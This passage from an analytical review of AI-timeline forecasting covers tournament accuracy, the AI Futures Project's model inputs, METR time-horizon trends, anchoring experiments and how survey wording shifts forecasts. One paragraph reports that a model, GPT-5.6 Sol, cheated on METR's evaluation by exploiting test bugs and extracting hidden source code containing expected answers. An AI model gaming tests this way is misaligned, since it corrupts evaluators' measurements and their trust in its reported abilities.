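If these probabilities were scored as answers to yes-or-no questions, the experts' average Brier score would be 0.58 and the superforecasters' would be 0.82. Always answering 50% would have scored 0.25. However, the four results are not independent, because the same advances in language models contributed to all of them.

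Individual forecasters did not beat two mechanical rules, one that predicts no change and one that continues the current trend. Simple extrapolation might therefore have done better than the forecasters, but the published result does not quite establish that. The comparison covers all 38 questions, including those on climate technology and weapons. Both rules did well partly because many questions asked about rare events that did not happen or quantities that changed slowly.

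On the AI benchmarks alone, a forecast of no change would have been very inaccurate. Continuing the trend would probably have beaten the superforecasters, but a forecaster would first have had to choose the trend. A percentage score cannot keep doubling, so the forecast depends on which curve is fitted, and an Olympiad gold medal is a single event with no obvious series to extend.

Combining people's forecasts improved accuracy much more than choosing a particular group. Taking the median improved it by about one standard deviation, while the most and least accurate groups in the tournament differed by only 0.18 standard deviations. The medians still did not beat trend extrapolation, and the evidence that they beat the no-change rule was weak.

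Forecasters expected too much progress on the climate questions, which makes it harder to conclude that they generally expect too little change. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024 and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Superforecasters also expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year and experts expected 0.60 million, but the machines captured only 0.01 million. The experts were more optimistic than the superforecasters about both AI and climate technology, which made them more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate. Their advantage on AI may therefore come partly from enthusiasm for their own field.

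### Forecasters who adjust their own model

The AI Futures Project's forecasters say they depart from their own model, which simulates how quickly developers will reach an Automated Coder as AI takes over more of the research. Each gives an "all-things-considered" forecast that can include evidence from outside the model. For example, *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) extrapolates the revenue of leading AI companies, which was about $20 billion and growing 4.1-fold a year, to $100 trillion around the end of 2031. The forecasters gave this extrapolation some weight, although they did not know how much revenue would indicate AGI.

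In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues published these forecasts for the Automated Coder, assuming that development goes as fast as is technically feasible.

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

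They share a model, but their medians differ by up to 26 months and their 80% ranges run from 3 years to 43. Much of the disagreement enters through the inputs, which is easiest to see in a simpler calculation from the same update. It uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers, and assumes that uplift minus 1 doubles at a constant rate:

months to Automated Coder = doubling time × log₂((required uplift − 1) / (current uplift − 1))

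Kokotajlo's medians were a current uplift of 2, a required uplift of 20 and a doubling time of 5 months. These give 5 × log₂(19), or 21 months, which puts the date at May 2028. His stated median was six months earlier. Not all of this gap comes from his judgment after seeing the result, because his forecast also draws on the full model, and the group expects uplift to grow somewhat faster than exponentially.

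Kokotajlo also had to use judgment to choose the inputs. METR had measured an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2 but thought selection bias had lowered the result, since people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. Anthropic's employees reported an average uplift of 4. The employee surveys, after a correction for an unusually strong model, implied a doubling time of about 3.5 months. Kokotajlo chose 5 months, partly out of deference to Lifland and the researcher Ryan Greenblatt.

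| Current uplift | Arrival if the doubling time is 3.5 months | Arrival if it is 5 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | July 2028 | May 2029 |
| 2 | November 2027 | May 2028 |
| 4 | May 2027 | September 2027 |

These dates span two years, even though some evidence supports each input. Judgment played an even clearer role in the April update. Kokotajlo had thought an Automated Coder would need an 80% time horizon of three years, but he lowered this to one year because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. With his doubling time of 4 months, that change alone moves the date about six months earlier.

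In 2025, the pseudonymous critic titotal had criticized this mixture of modeling and judgment in an earlier model behind *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates its own development during 2027. titotal argued that the model had very little empirical validation, and in particular that nothing in the data supported its assumption that time horizons might grow faster than exponentially. titotal also objected that the forecasters had replaced a fitted curve for RE-Bench, a set of machine learning research tasks, with their own guess about when AI would master it.

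Replying for himself and Kokotajlo, Lifland conceded several errors, including a published graph that did not represent a typical run of the model, and they paid titotal a $500 bounty. He defended the RE-Bench adjustment on the grounds that one alternative curve leveled off at a score of 0.5, although existing solutions score 1.0. He responded to the larger objection by arguing that nobody could validate every important part of such a model, and that theirs was still the least bad one available.

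The forecast depended heavily on the assumption that growth was inherently faster than exponential. Lifland gave this a 45% probability, before counting any speedup from AI doing research. In his updated model, the chance of superhuman coders by the end of 2027 was roughly 25–40%. He thought the chance would be much lower, though still above 10%, for someone very confident that growth was not inherently faster than exponential.

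Another participant in the discussion argued that the intuitions of people with good forecasting records have some value, but are a different kind of evidence from a measured trend. Lifland mostly agreed. He admitted that he had probably tuned parameters to fit his beliefs to some extent, and that having so many free parameters was a reason to distrust the forecasts. The model had also changed beliefs, since Kokotajlo had moved his timelines to 2028 in significant part because of it.

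titotal was right about the point that matters most to someone who sees such a model's date in a survey. The model and its builders' forecasts are largely the same evidence, so an expert should not move once for the model and again for Kokotajlo's median. The reply is also right that any AGI forecast needs guesses about things nobody has measured. But being the least bad model available doesn't make a model accurate, and an expert could reasonably agree with Lifland about that and still give it little weight.

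AI progress in 2025 was slower than the AI 2027 scenario predicted. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, estimated that quantitative measures had advanced at about 65% of the predicted pace, later raised to about 75%. Their August update put overall progress at 70–90%. tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, gave GPT-5's 80% time horizon as 25 minutes, and a commenter replied that the scenario's faster-than-exponential line showed four hours by the end of that year. The longest horizon METR had measured was still below four hours in May 2026. That line may come from the graph Lifland had conceded was unrepresentative, so Lifland and Kokotajlo's scoring is better evidence.

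In November 2026 the error went the other way, and the model proved to have underestimated how much AI was speeding up progress. Lifland and colleagues concluded that AI itself was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, based on METR's investigation of Anthropic, which attributed perhaps 80% of the company's recent acceleration to AI. Less than three months earlier, the probability of a speedup that large by November had been less than 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive of the three.

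The forecasters responded by keeping only the simulated futures that matched the new estimate. In those, the median arrival date for a "superhuman AI researcher" was February 2027. The term means a system so good that a company would rather lose all its human researchers than give it up. When the forecasters also required the speedup to have been 1.2 in May, the date moved later. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. The forecasters decided that the system would probably arrive during 2027, but they reached no firm conclusion about why their model had been wrong.

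The filtered date may be unreliable because filtering keeps only the unusual runs, which may match the speedup for the wrong reasons. Filtering also treats 1.7 as known, although METR considered anything from 1.3 to 3 plausible for the total speedup. Outsiders cannot properly check the estimate either. Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that METR spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic, but that the company redacted most of the reasoning behind the 80% figure from the public report.

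Other forecasters reacted less strongly. The blogger Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thought the updates were in the right direction but gave the same milestone a somewhat under 50% chance of arriving in 2027. He also complained that many people were only now making revisions that earlier public evidence had justified.

### Why recent underestimates do not settle the long run

When progress is fast, every forecaster who expected slower progress looks wrong, whatever their method. Suppose the time horizon has doubled every 128 days for two years, as one forecaster expected, while another expected it to double every 213 days. The first forecaster has done better on every question so far. But if the doubling time then returns to 213 days and the first forecaster keeps extrapolating the fast rate, their date for a target ten doublings away will be 850 days too early.

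*METR Time Horizons* puts recent growth at about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024, and expects it to slow in 2026 or 2027. It argues that a company can expand reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward, much faster than its total computing budget only while this training uses a small share of its computing power. Measurements from spring 2026 show no such slowdown, so the argument may be wrong or too early.

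The fast trend is also based on few tasks. *How to game the METR plot* counts only 14 tasks that take between one and four hours, the range in which the best models advanced during 2025. A few of those tasks could have strongly influenced the measured pace. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) improved the suite by expanding it from 170 tasks to 228 and raising the number that take at least eight hours from 14 to 31.

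Forecasters who relied on trends have also been wrong in both directions. The author who started from METR's trend forecast too low, and the panel's medians, if they came from the seven-month estimate, were also too low. *AI 2027* was too high. Advice to follow a trend needs to specify the starting year, the shape of the curve and how long to extend it.

For forecasts of the same benchmark over the next year or two, the record supports giving a measured trend more weight than the panel seems to have given it in its median forecasts. But the record is a poor guide to whether the trend will last until 2040 or 2050.

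### Scoring forecasts before the outcome is known

Organizers who cannot wait until 2050 can score forecasters on **near-term proxies**, such as next year's time horizon, to get quick feedback on whether they understand the current trend. But in the tournament, the correlations between forecasters' accuracy on resolved short-run questions and their estimates of long-term risks were all close to zero, so accuracy scores were no help in judging which side of the long-run dispute was more credible. The questions covered many subjects besides AI, and the risk estimates were not forecasts of AGI dates, so a more closely matched proxy might work better.

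The proxy can also become harder to measure. In June, METR (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon depended heavily on how evaluators treated cheating. The model exploited bugs in the tests, such as by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer, and METR detected more cheating than in any public model it had evaluated with the same setup. A forecaster's score could then depend more on how evaluators treat cheating than on her understanding of AI.

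Success on a benchmark also doesn't guarantee similar success at work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that its agents' estimated success rate on real research tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. A model with an 80% horizon of three hours on METR's suite should succeed on about 80% of the suite's three-hour tasks. The success rate at OpenAI also varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing code that runs and serves models.

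Checking forecasts before their deadline creates a further bias. A prediction that AI will not do something by December can be proved wrong in July, but it can't be proved right until the deadline passes. Underestimates will therefore make up a larger share of the forecasts settled by mid-year than of those settled by the end of the year. An early review can also mistake an accurate forecast for an underestimate. *Hurtling through 2026*, which scored ten forecasts five months early, at first judged that AI had clearly refuted a prediction about papers in top mathematics journals, then found the case more ambiguous.

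**Conditional questions** ask how an earlier event would change a later forecast. Suppose an expert gives AGI by 2040 a 40% chance, and gives a 50% chance that the 80% horizon will pass eight hours by the end of 2027. She says she would raise her AGI forecast to 50% if it does and lower it to 30% if it does not. Her answers are consistent, because 0.5 × 0.50 + 0.5 × 0.30 = 0.40. Her forecast would move by 10 percentage points either way, so the question is informative for her. If an event had only a 2% chance of happening but would raise her forecast to 90%, asking about it would reveal an average movement of only about 2 points.

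In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) looked for informative questions about whether AI would cause human extinction by 2100. They interviewed 24 experts and superforecasters about events that would change their minds and turned the answers into 75 questions. Eight superforecasters then estimated how much the answer to each would change their forecasts. Among questions that resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as popular AI questions on forecasting platforms.

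The scores were still low in absolute terms. On a scale where 100% is the most informative a question could be, the best question that resolves by 2030 scored 3.55%. That question was whether AI systems would do large-scale administrative harm, such as freezing the assets of at least 1% of a country's population for over a year. A popular platform question about whether machines would match human intelligence scored 0.14%. The method also took a lot of work, and its scores came from only eight people, who were relatively skeptical of the risk.

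More fundamentally, conditional questions only show what forecasters expect to learn. Once the eight-hour question resolves, an organizer can score the expert's 50% and check whether she updates her forecast of the distant outcome as she said she would, but nobody can yet score the updated forecast. She may also have good reasons not to update as she said, for instance if the horizon passed eight hours only because METR changed its tasks.

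Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, say the difficulty is that feedback is slow and proxies for long-run outcomes are hard to find. **Reciprocal scoring** avoids waiting for the outcome by rewarding each forecaster for how closely she predicts the median forecast of a separate group of skilled forecasters. If she expects that group to think carefully and has no other way to guess its answer, she has a reason to forecast as accurately as she can.

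The score's weakness is that it rewards agreement. Experts lose points for using an insight that others have missed, and nobody loses points for a mistake that both groups share. Showing experts a model makes this worse. Suppose an expert believes AGI will arrive in 2045 but knows that everyone in the other group saw a model date of 2032. She might predict that their median will be 2041, and the scoring rule would reward that answer even if the model had not changed her mind. Not showing the model to the other group would weaken this incentive, but she could still expect them to know the published trend.

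## How anchoring arises

Anchoring occurs when a displayed number pulls a forecaster's estimate towards it more than the number's information value justifies. It can happen without any incentive, whereas an expert who enters a date because she expects other forecasters to choose it is responding to one. A forecaster who learns something from a model's prediction also moves towards it, so movement alone is not evidence of bias.

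### How much movement is justified

By the earlier formula for α, the justified weight on the model is 1 − α, or s² / (s² + m²), where s is the expert's typical error and m is the model's. The panelist who moved from 2050 to 2044 after seeing 2035 gave the model a weight of 0.4. If her typical error is 10 years and the model's is 20, the justified weight is 0.2, which would have moved her only to 2047. The other three years are anchoring. If the model's typical error is also 10 years, the justified weight is 0.5, and she moved too little.

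Nobody knows the typical error of an AGI forecast, so a survey organizer cannot calculate how much weight forecasters should give a model's prediction. A cleaner test for anchoring is to show people a number they believe to be arbitrary. They have no reason to give that number any weight, so any movement towards it is anchoring.

Collins (2025), in *Is following AI advice "anchoring bias"?*, describes the best-known anchoring experiment, which Tversky and Kahneman ran in 1974. They spun a wheel numbered from 0 to 100 and rigged to stop at 10 or 65. Participants first judged whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was above or below that number, then estimated the percentage. Those who saw 10 estimated 25%, and those who saw 65 estimated 45%. The 55-point difference between the anchors therefore moved the estimates by 20 points, a weight of 0.36 on the anchor.

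That is more than twice the weight of 0.14 that volunteers on SAGE gave to a statistical forecast containing real information. The comparison is loose, because the volunteers also had a chart and could do their own research, whereas few people know much about United Nations membership. But it suggests that the weight people give a number depends heavily on how much they already know, as well as on how good the number is.

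An organizer could run the same test on AI experts by telling them that a date had been drawn at random, then showing some of them 2032 and others 2060. If the second group's median forecast were later, the difference would be due to anchoring.

### Two explanations for the pull

Tversky and Kahneman thought that people start from the anchor and adjust until they reach a plausible answer. Adjusting takes effort, so they tend to stop too soon. Suppose an expert finds any AGI date from 2038 to 2060 plausible. If a model predicts 2032, she moves later and stops near 2038, but if it predicts 2070, she moves earlier and stops near 2060. Her two forecasts would be 22 years apart despite the same beliefs, and the gap would be larger if she were less certain.

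It can be sensible to stop adjusting from an anchor early when time is short. *Deciding Fast and Slow* (Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) cites earlier work that treats insufficient adjustment as a rational trade-off between accuracy and time.

However, insufficient adjustment cannot explain every case. Shu (2018), in *Debias Human Judgment with a Common Decision Bias*, points out that plausible anchors also affect estimates, even though someone who starts from a plausible anchor has no reason to adjust. Anchors that people see too briefly to notice also affect estimates, and people cannot deliberately adjust from an anchor they did not notice.

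In 1997, Strack and Mussweiler argued for a different explanation, in which people test whether the anchor could be the right answer and this brings to mind facts that fit it. Those facts are still fresh when people make their own estimate. In one of their experiments, people first compared the height of the Brandenburg Gate with an anchor, which then affected their estimates of its height more than its width. If the number had simply stuck in people's minds, it should have affected both similarly, but facts suggesting that a gate is tall are little help in estimating its width.

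An expert who sees a model's forecast of 2035 beside the answer box might think of coding agents and AI companies' revenue, whereas if she had seen 2070, she might have thought of how much trouble robots still have with housework. She could give honest reasons for her answer in either case, so asking her would not establish whether the model influenced her. A language model that explains its forecast could strengthen the effect by supplying the supporting facts. Rastogi and colleagues cite experiments in which explanations supporting an AI's decision tended to increase over-reliance.

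Anchoring also depends on how much attention people pay to the number. In research that Shu reviews, people anchored on an arbitrary number after comparing it with a closely related number, but not after counting its digits. A survey that asks whether AGI will arrive before or after the model's date therefore probably causes more anchoring than one that only shows the date.

Anchoring strongly on a prediction can be useful if the prediction is accurate. In Shu's experiment, people making hiring judgments were more consistent and more accurate when they first saw predictions from an outside source. Those predictions gave every piece of information about an applicant equal weight, so participants who had worked out a better weighting did best by following them less. People with more hiring experience also adjusted their judgments less towards the predictions.

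In this experiment, more precise predictions influenced people more, and knowing whether a prediction came from an expert or a formula made no difference to how far they followed it. AI timeline models often produce a month and a year. If precision affects AI experts the same way, "July 2027" would move them more than "the late 2020s", even though the data cannot support a forecast to the nearest month.

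### When trust looks like bias

Shu uses "anchoring" for any pull towards a number, including one that improves accuracy. This is common in psychology, but it makes it easy to mistake reasonable trust for bias. Rastogi and colleagues use a stricter definition. In simplified form, their model of someone combining her own evidence with an AI's prediction is

final odds = odds from her own evidence × (odds from the AI's prediction)^β

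People give the AI its proper weight when β is 1, and they anchor on it when β is above 1. The proper weight depends on the AI's accuracy, which people can judge only from the evidence they have.

In their experiments, workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk and a statistical model each predicted whether students would pass or fail a class. The researchers told workers that the model was 85% accurate and chose 15 training examples to match. According to Collins, the model's accuracy on the test set was actually 66.5%. In the first experiment, the researchers also reversed eight of the model's predictions in the 36 trials after training, which lowered its accuracy in those trials to 58%.

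In the second experiment, Rastogi and colleagues trained the model without three useful facts that workers could see, including how long each student studied. They again told workers that the model was 85% accurate, although its true accuracy was about 60%. When the model was wrong, workers who saw its predictions did worse than those who worked without it. The researchers took this as evidence that anchoring bias reduces accuracy.

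Consider a worker with no opinion about a student. If she believes the model is right 85% of the time, she should accept odds of 0.85 to 0.15, or 5.7 to 1, that its prediction is correct. At the true accuracy of 60%, the odds are only 1.5 to 1. A researcher who judged her by the true accuracy would calculate

β = log(5.7) / log(1.5) = 4.3

and conclude that she was severely anchored. Judged by the accuracy she had been given, her β is exactly 1.

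Collins is right that the experiment does not show anchoring. Workers could have avoided all harm from the model's mistakes only by ignoring it completely, and they would then have lost its help when it was right. Workers who saw the model did markedly better on the questions it got right than workers who did not see it. Overall accuracy was much the same in every group.

The first experiment is only slightly better evidence. Workers had between 10 and 25 seconds for each prediction, and those with more time disagreed more often with the reversed predictions, which is consistent with insufficient adjustment. But Collins notes that the result was barely statistically significant and that the researchers had not preregistered their analysis. The workers may also have accepted the model's answer unless they spotted a problem with it. More time would help them spot problems, even if they weren't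 adjusting from an anchor.

An AI expert may rely too much on a timeline model because she thinks it is more accurate than it is, or because seeing its date moves her forecast further than her own opinion of the model justifies. Only the second is anchoring. Better information about the model's record would help with the first problem but might not reduce anchoring. Researchers could distinguish the two in a survey by asking how large an error she expects the model to make, then comparing the weight she gives the model with the weight her answer implies.

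Collins thinks people usually rely on good models too little. He reanalyzed data from *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* on participants who had chosen to use the model's forecasts. Of the groups that could alter the forecasts, one made changes that had no effect on accuracy on average, and another made changes that increased the error. This is good evidence of under-reliance in tasks where the model has already proved more accurate than people. No AI timeline model has been shown to be more accurate than experts at predicting AGI, so under-reliance may not be the more common mistake in timeline forecasting.

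### The latest point on a chart

Forecasters often see a chart of past progress along with the model's predicted date, and the latest point on the chart can act as a second anchor. When people extend a series by eye, they tend to forecast less change than the past data imply. They also underestimate exponential growth, often because they add a similar amount at each step when they should multiply. Most of the research behind these two findings used artificial series or data from business and finance, not AI benchmarks.

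Time horizons illustrate how large the resulting error could be. The table extrapolates 17 months, to May 2026, from GPT-4's 4 minutes in March 2023 and o1's 40 minutes in December 2024.

| Method | 50% horizon in May 2026 |
|---|---|
| No change after o1 | 40 minutes |
| Straight line through both points | 69 minutes |
| Constant growth rate | 4.3 hours |
| METR's measurement | at least 16 hours |

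A forecaster who extended the straight line would have expected the horizon to grow by less than a factor of two. Assuming a constant growth rate would have given a much closer forecast, but still one that was too low, because progress sped up. A forecaster who understands exponential growth can therefore still guess too low.

A chart and a projected date can move a forecast in opposite directions. At METR's 131-day doubling time, the horizon reaches one work-month in July 2027. A forecaster who looks at the chart but damps the trend, expecting only half that growth rate, would predict October 2028, 15 months later. If she then sees the projected date of July 2027 and gives it a weight of 0.14, her forecast moves only two months earlier, to August 2028. A researcher who saw only her final answer would think she had mostly ignored the model.

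A trial could separate these effects by randomly assigning people to see the chart, the date, both or neither. In Abeliuk's trial, both groups saw a chart, so any pull from its last point would have affected both, and the weight of 0.14 measures only what the model's forecast added.

The Forecasting Research Institute's survey is weak evidence that a shared starting value affects forecasts. Experts, superforecasters and the public nearly agreed on the longest 80% horizon by the end of 2026, but their medians for when AI would complete eight-hour tasks differed by up to nine years. If panelists saw the 1.5-hour record with the first question, it may have drawn their answers together. But that question also looked only eight months ahead, which left less room for disagreement.

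Damping can be justified, because many trends do flatten. A pull towards the latest value, like a pull towards a model's predicted date, is anchoring only if it is stronger than experience with similar trends justifies.

### Fixed years and fixed probabilities

The wording of a question can affect the answer even when forecasters see no chart or model. Surveys ask about timelines in two main ways. A fixed-year question asks for the probability that AI will reach a milestone within, say, 10, 20 or 40 years. A fixed-probability question asks how many years it will be until the probability reaches 10%, 50% or 90%. Someone with a settled forecast would describe the same distribution in either format.

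AI researchers give very different timelines depending on the question format. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers in autumn 2023. They asked when high-level machine intelligence would arrive, meaning that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The 50% date was 34 years away in the fixed-year format and 17 years away in the fixed-probability format. The organizers assign each person one format at random for the whole survey (Grace, 2025, *FAQ: Expert Survey on Progress in AI methodology*), so differences between the two groups probably don't explain the gap.

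Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022) found a similar effect in a separate survey, reported in *Forecasting AI Progress: Evidence from a Survey of Machine Learning Researchers*. They analyzed forecasts from 296 researchers, most of whom answered in late 2019. Those shown fixed probabilities gave timelines 57% shorter than those shown fixed years.

These results depend partly on curves that researchers fitted to each person's three answers. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) also includes the raw answers from the 2023 survey. The table gives the medians for high-level machine intelligence and for full automation of labor, the point at which machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people.

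| Milestone | Fixed probabilities: years until 10%, 50%, 90% | Fixed years: probability by each year |
|---|---|---|
| High-level machine intelligence | 5, 20, 50 | 10% in 10 years, 30% in 20, 50% in 40 |
| Full automation of labor | 40, 70, 100 | 0% in 10 years, 2% in 20, 10% in 50 |

For high-level machine intelligence, the median answers reached a 10% chance and a 50% chance twice as far in the future when the question fixed the years. The effect was proportionally smaller for full automation of labor, where the median answers reached a 10% chance after 50 years instead of 40.

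The numbers in the question may be anchors. Someone who sees 10, 20 and 40 years may assume that these are reasonable times to consider and spread her probability across them. Organizers could test this by giving randomly assigned groups different lists of years. In the fixed-probability format, forecasters say when the milestone will be 90% likely, which suggests that there is such a date. Someone who doubts that machines will ever replace every worker can enter 0% for each year in the fixed-years format, but must enter an enormous number of years in the fixed-probability format.

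Whatever its cause, the 17-year difference between formats is stronger evidence of bias in AI experts' timeline forecasts than any experiment with student grades. The format someone receives contains no information about AI, so it should not affect her forecast. The difference is also larger than the 13-year gap between the expert's 2045 and the model's 2032 in the earlier example. If people who saw a model answered in one format and the control group answered in the other, researchers could easily mistake the effect of the format for an effect of the model.

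Grace and colleagues do not know which format is more accurate and give both equal weight. Outcomes so far are inconclusive. In *Through a Glass Darkly*, Alexander found that nine milestones from the 2022 survey had happened earlier than its median forecast and none later, which favors fixed probabilities because they give earlier dates. But the 2016 survey's forecasts were too early for six milestones and too late for six others, so which format looks better may depend mostly on how fast AI was advancing at the time.

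Example probabilities can have an even larger effect. Karger and colleagues found that the examples given with a question shifted people's risk estimates by orders of magnitude. Someone who has just read about a one-in-a-million event may consider 0.01% a substantial risk. Without examples, she might have entered 1% because it was the smallest number that came to mind. For timeline forecasts, the effect would probably be largest for the earliest years, for which many people give AGI a very low probability. It may be much smaller near the median.

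### All tasks or all occupations

The wording of the milestone affects the 50% date even more than the format does. Researchers consistently put full automation of labor more than half a century after high-level machine intelligence, even though machines that can do every task should also be able to do every occupation, or come close.

| Survey | High-level machine intelligence | Full automation of labor | Gap |
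|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

The last row comes from the survey in AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press account in Portfolio, reports that the organizers collected the answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. They invited researchers at 19,874 email addresses and received 2,052 responses, of which they analyzed 1,580. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, since those companies now publish less at the venues the survey samples from. The forecasts were also more than 18 months old when they were published, so they are a poor guide to what researchers think now.

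Grace and colleagues cannot explain the gap either, but they suggest several possible causes. Only the question about high-level machine intelligence includes an instruction to assume that science continues without major disruption. Some respondents may think of occupations as involving more physical work than tasks do. Others may imagine employers replacing their workers, although both questions include an instruction to consider feasibility, not adoption. Even Sarma and colleagues, who reviewed the field this year, misread the full-automation estimate as requiring economic deployment.

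The order of the questions could also matter. Before estimating when machines could do every occupation, respondents considered truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, then named an occupation they expected to be among the last that machines could fully take over. This resembles what Strack and Mussweiler described, because thinking of the hardest job to automate brings to mind reasons for delay. It might explain part of the gap, though apparently nobody has tested it by changing the order.

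The occupations people named are some evidence that they were not mainly thinking of physical work. The most common category was computing and mathematics, with 91 answers, followed by the sciences with 77. Healthcare had 56.

Adamczewski found that reports mention the high-level machine intelligence result far more often than the full-automation result, so he recommends combining the two. The table compares his analysis with the approach of Grace and colleagues.

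| Analysis of the 2023 survey | 20% chance by | 50% chance by | 80% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-level machine intelligence | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| Full automation of labor | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Adamczewski's combination | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

Adamczewski's calculation puts the 50% date for full automation at 2110 instead of the published 2116. More surprisingly, his combined forecast reaches 80% earlier than the forecast from either question alone. This is because he takes the median of people's probabilities for each year, while Grace and colleagues take the mean. Respondents who expect full automation to take many centuries hold down the mean in later years but have little effect on the median. He has very low confidence that using the median is an improvement, and only moderate confidence that combining the two questions is.

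Combining the questions prevents people from choosing whichever date suits their argument, but it doesn't show which answer is closer to the truth. Researchers' answers also vary widely around the combined median of 2073. A quarter of researchers gave automation by 2048 less than a 1% chance, and another quarter gave it more than 60%. Many answers about full automation of labor by 2080 or 2100 were close to either 0% or 100%. If there is no room for the full range, Adamczewski recommends reporting two points from the distribution, such as 20% by 2048 and 80% by 2103.

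For a hybrid forecast, the large gap means that a model's date could fall between an expert's answers to the two questions. A model date of 2060, for example, would be 18 years later than the 2024 median for high-level machine intelligence and 38 years earlier than the median for full automation. An expert who gave those median answers and then moved both towards 2060 would forecast high-level machine intelligence later and full automation earlier, even if she had learned nothing that distinguished the two milestones.

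### A familiar distance from today

Forecasters may also anchor on a length of time. Alexander suggests that people choose a number of years that sounds right for the problem's difficulty, such as five years for something moderately hard. If people give the same number each time the survey is repeated, the predicted date gets later. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the paper on the 2016 survey, reports median forecasts of 50, 100 and 200 years until a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of full automation. These round numbers look more like quick guesses than the output of a detailed model.

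Alexander compared forecasts for 32 AI milestones made in 2016 and 2022. The predicted dates moved later by a median of three years. They would have moved by six years if forecasters had kept predicting that each milestone was the same number of years away, and not at all if they had kept to their original dates. A setback in AI could also have caused such a shift, but AI advanced quickly during this period.

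Forecasts for milestones that AI had already reached make that explanation even less likely. A poker program beat top human players in 2019, but respondents in 2022 predicted that AI would become good enough in 2027 to win the World Series of Poker. Some may have assumed that the question meant something harder. That assumption would not explain the forecasts for the five milestones that ChatGPT reached three months after the survey closed, which respondents had expected to take between four and ten years.

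By contrast, the predicted wait for high-level machine intelligence fell from 45 years in 2016 to 18 in 2024, so a tendency to place it a fixed number of years away cannot explain those forecasts. Researchers must have responded to progress, at least after ChatGPT appeared. Before then, Zhang and colleagues found that the combined median forecast of 49 people who answered the question in both 2016 and 2019 moved later, from 2062 to 2076, though the sample was too small to rule out chance.

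If an expert always answers "20 years from now" while the model's date stays at 2035, the gap between their forecasts grows from 11 years in 2026 to 15 in 2030, even if her opinion of the model hasn't changed. Researchers who show a panel the same model every year could mistake this habit for growing distrust of the model.

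## How a displayed model can make forecasters overconfident

Seeing a model's prediction can narrow a forecaster's range as well as anchor its midpoint. An expert whose 80% range for AGI ran from 2033 to 2090 might see a model median of 2035 and change her range to 2032–2050. The new range is too narrow unless the model gave her enough information to justify the change.

*The trouble with overconfidence* (Moore and Healy, 2008) distinguishes three errors that psychologists call "overconfidence". Overestimation is thinking that one's performance is better than it is, such as expecting a Brier score of 0.10 and getting 0.20. Overplacement is ranking oneself too high among other people. Overprecision is being too sure of one's answer, which in a timeline forecast means giving too narrow a range.

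These errors do not always occur together. Moore and Healy found that on difficult tasks, people overestimate their own performance but also wrongly believe they did worse than others. Overprecision appears more persistent than the other two errors. An AI expert who says her colleagues are better at predicting AGI may therefore still give a range that is much too narrow.

### Measuring overprecision

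The usual measure of overconfidence is coverage, the share of outcomes that fall inside a forecaster's stated ranges. In *Overconfidence in Estimation* (1991), Block and Harper calculate that the 80% ranges in one of Tversky and Kahneman's demonstrations contained the true value 52% of the time.

People's ranges contain the true value less often when the quantity is unfamiliar, as the date of AGI is. Block and Harper asked students for 50% ranges, which should contain the true value half the time. For things the students had seen, such as the height of a soft-drink can, 49% of the ranges did. For unfamiliar quantities, such as the area of Singapore, only 29% did. The students gave wider ranges for the unfamiliar quantities, but not wide enough to make up for their larger errors.

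How often forecasters' ranges contain the truth also depends on how the question is asked. A post that Mandelkern co-wrote cites a study in which people's 80% ranges contained the truth 39% of the time when they gave a range, and 57% when they gave its two ends separately. If a trial used different formats for people who saw a model and people who did not, researchers could mistake the effect of the format for an effect of the model.

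Coverage has another weakness, because a forecaster could reach 80% by giving absurdly wide ranges for eight questions and absurdly narrow ones for two. Quantile loss, also called pinball loss, penalizes both. For a forecast q of the date by which the probability reaches τ, and an actual date y:

if y is later than q: loss = τ × (y − q)
if y is earlier than q: loss = (1 − τ) × (q − y)

For an 80% range, τ is 0.1 at the lower end and 0.9 at the upper end. Adding the two losses gives one-tenth of the range's width plus the number of years by which the outcome falls outside it. The table shows this total, where lower is better, for the two panelists from the first section who both had a median of 2050.

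| 80% range | AGI arrives in 2038 | AGI arrives in 2043 | AGI arrives in 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2033–2090 | 5.7 | 5.7 | 5.7 |
| 2045–2056 | 8.1 | 3.1 | 1.1 |

The narrower range misses 2043 by only two years, so it still does better. No measure can therefore show from one outcome that a forecaster is overprecise.

### Showing one model and hiding the others

A model's range usually covers uncertainty about its inputs but not the possibility that a different model is right. Suppose one model has a median of 2030 and another has a median of 2045, each with a symmetric distribution and a standard deviation of 4 years. An expert who thinks either is equally likely to be right should use an equal mixture of the two. Each median is 7.5 years from the midpoint, so

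standard deviation of the mixture = √(4² + 7.5²) = 8.5 years

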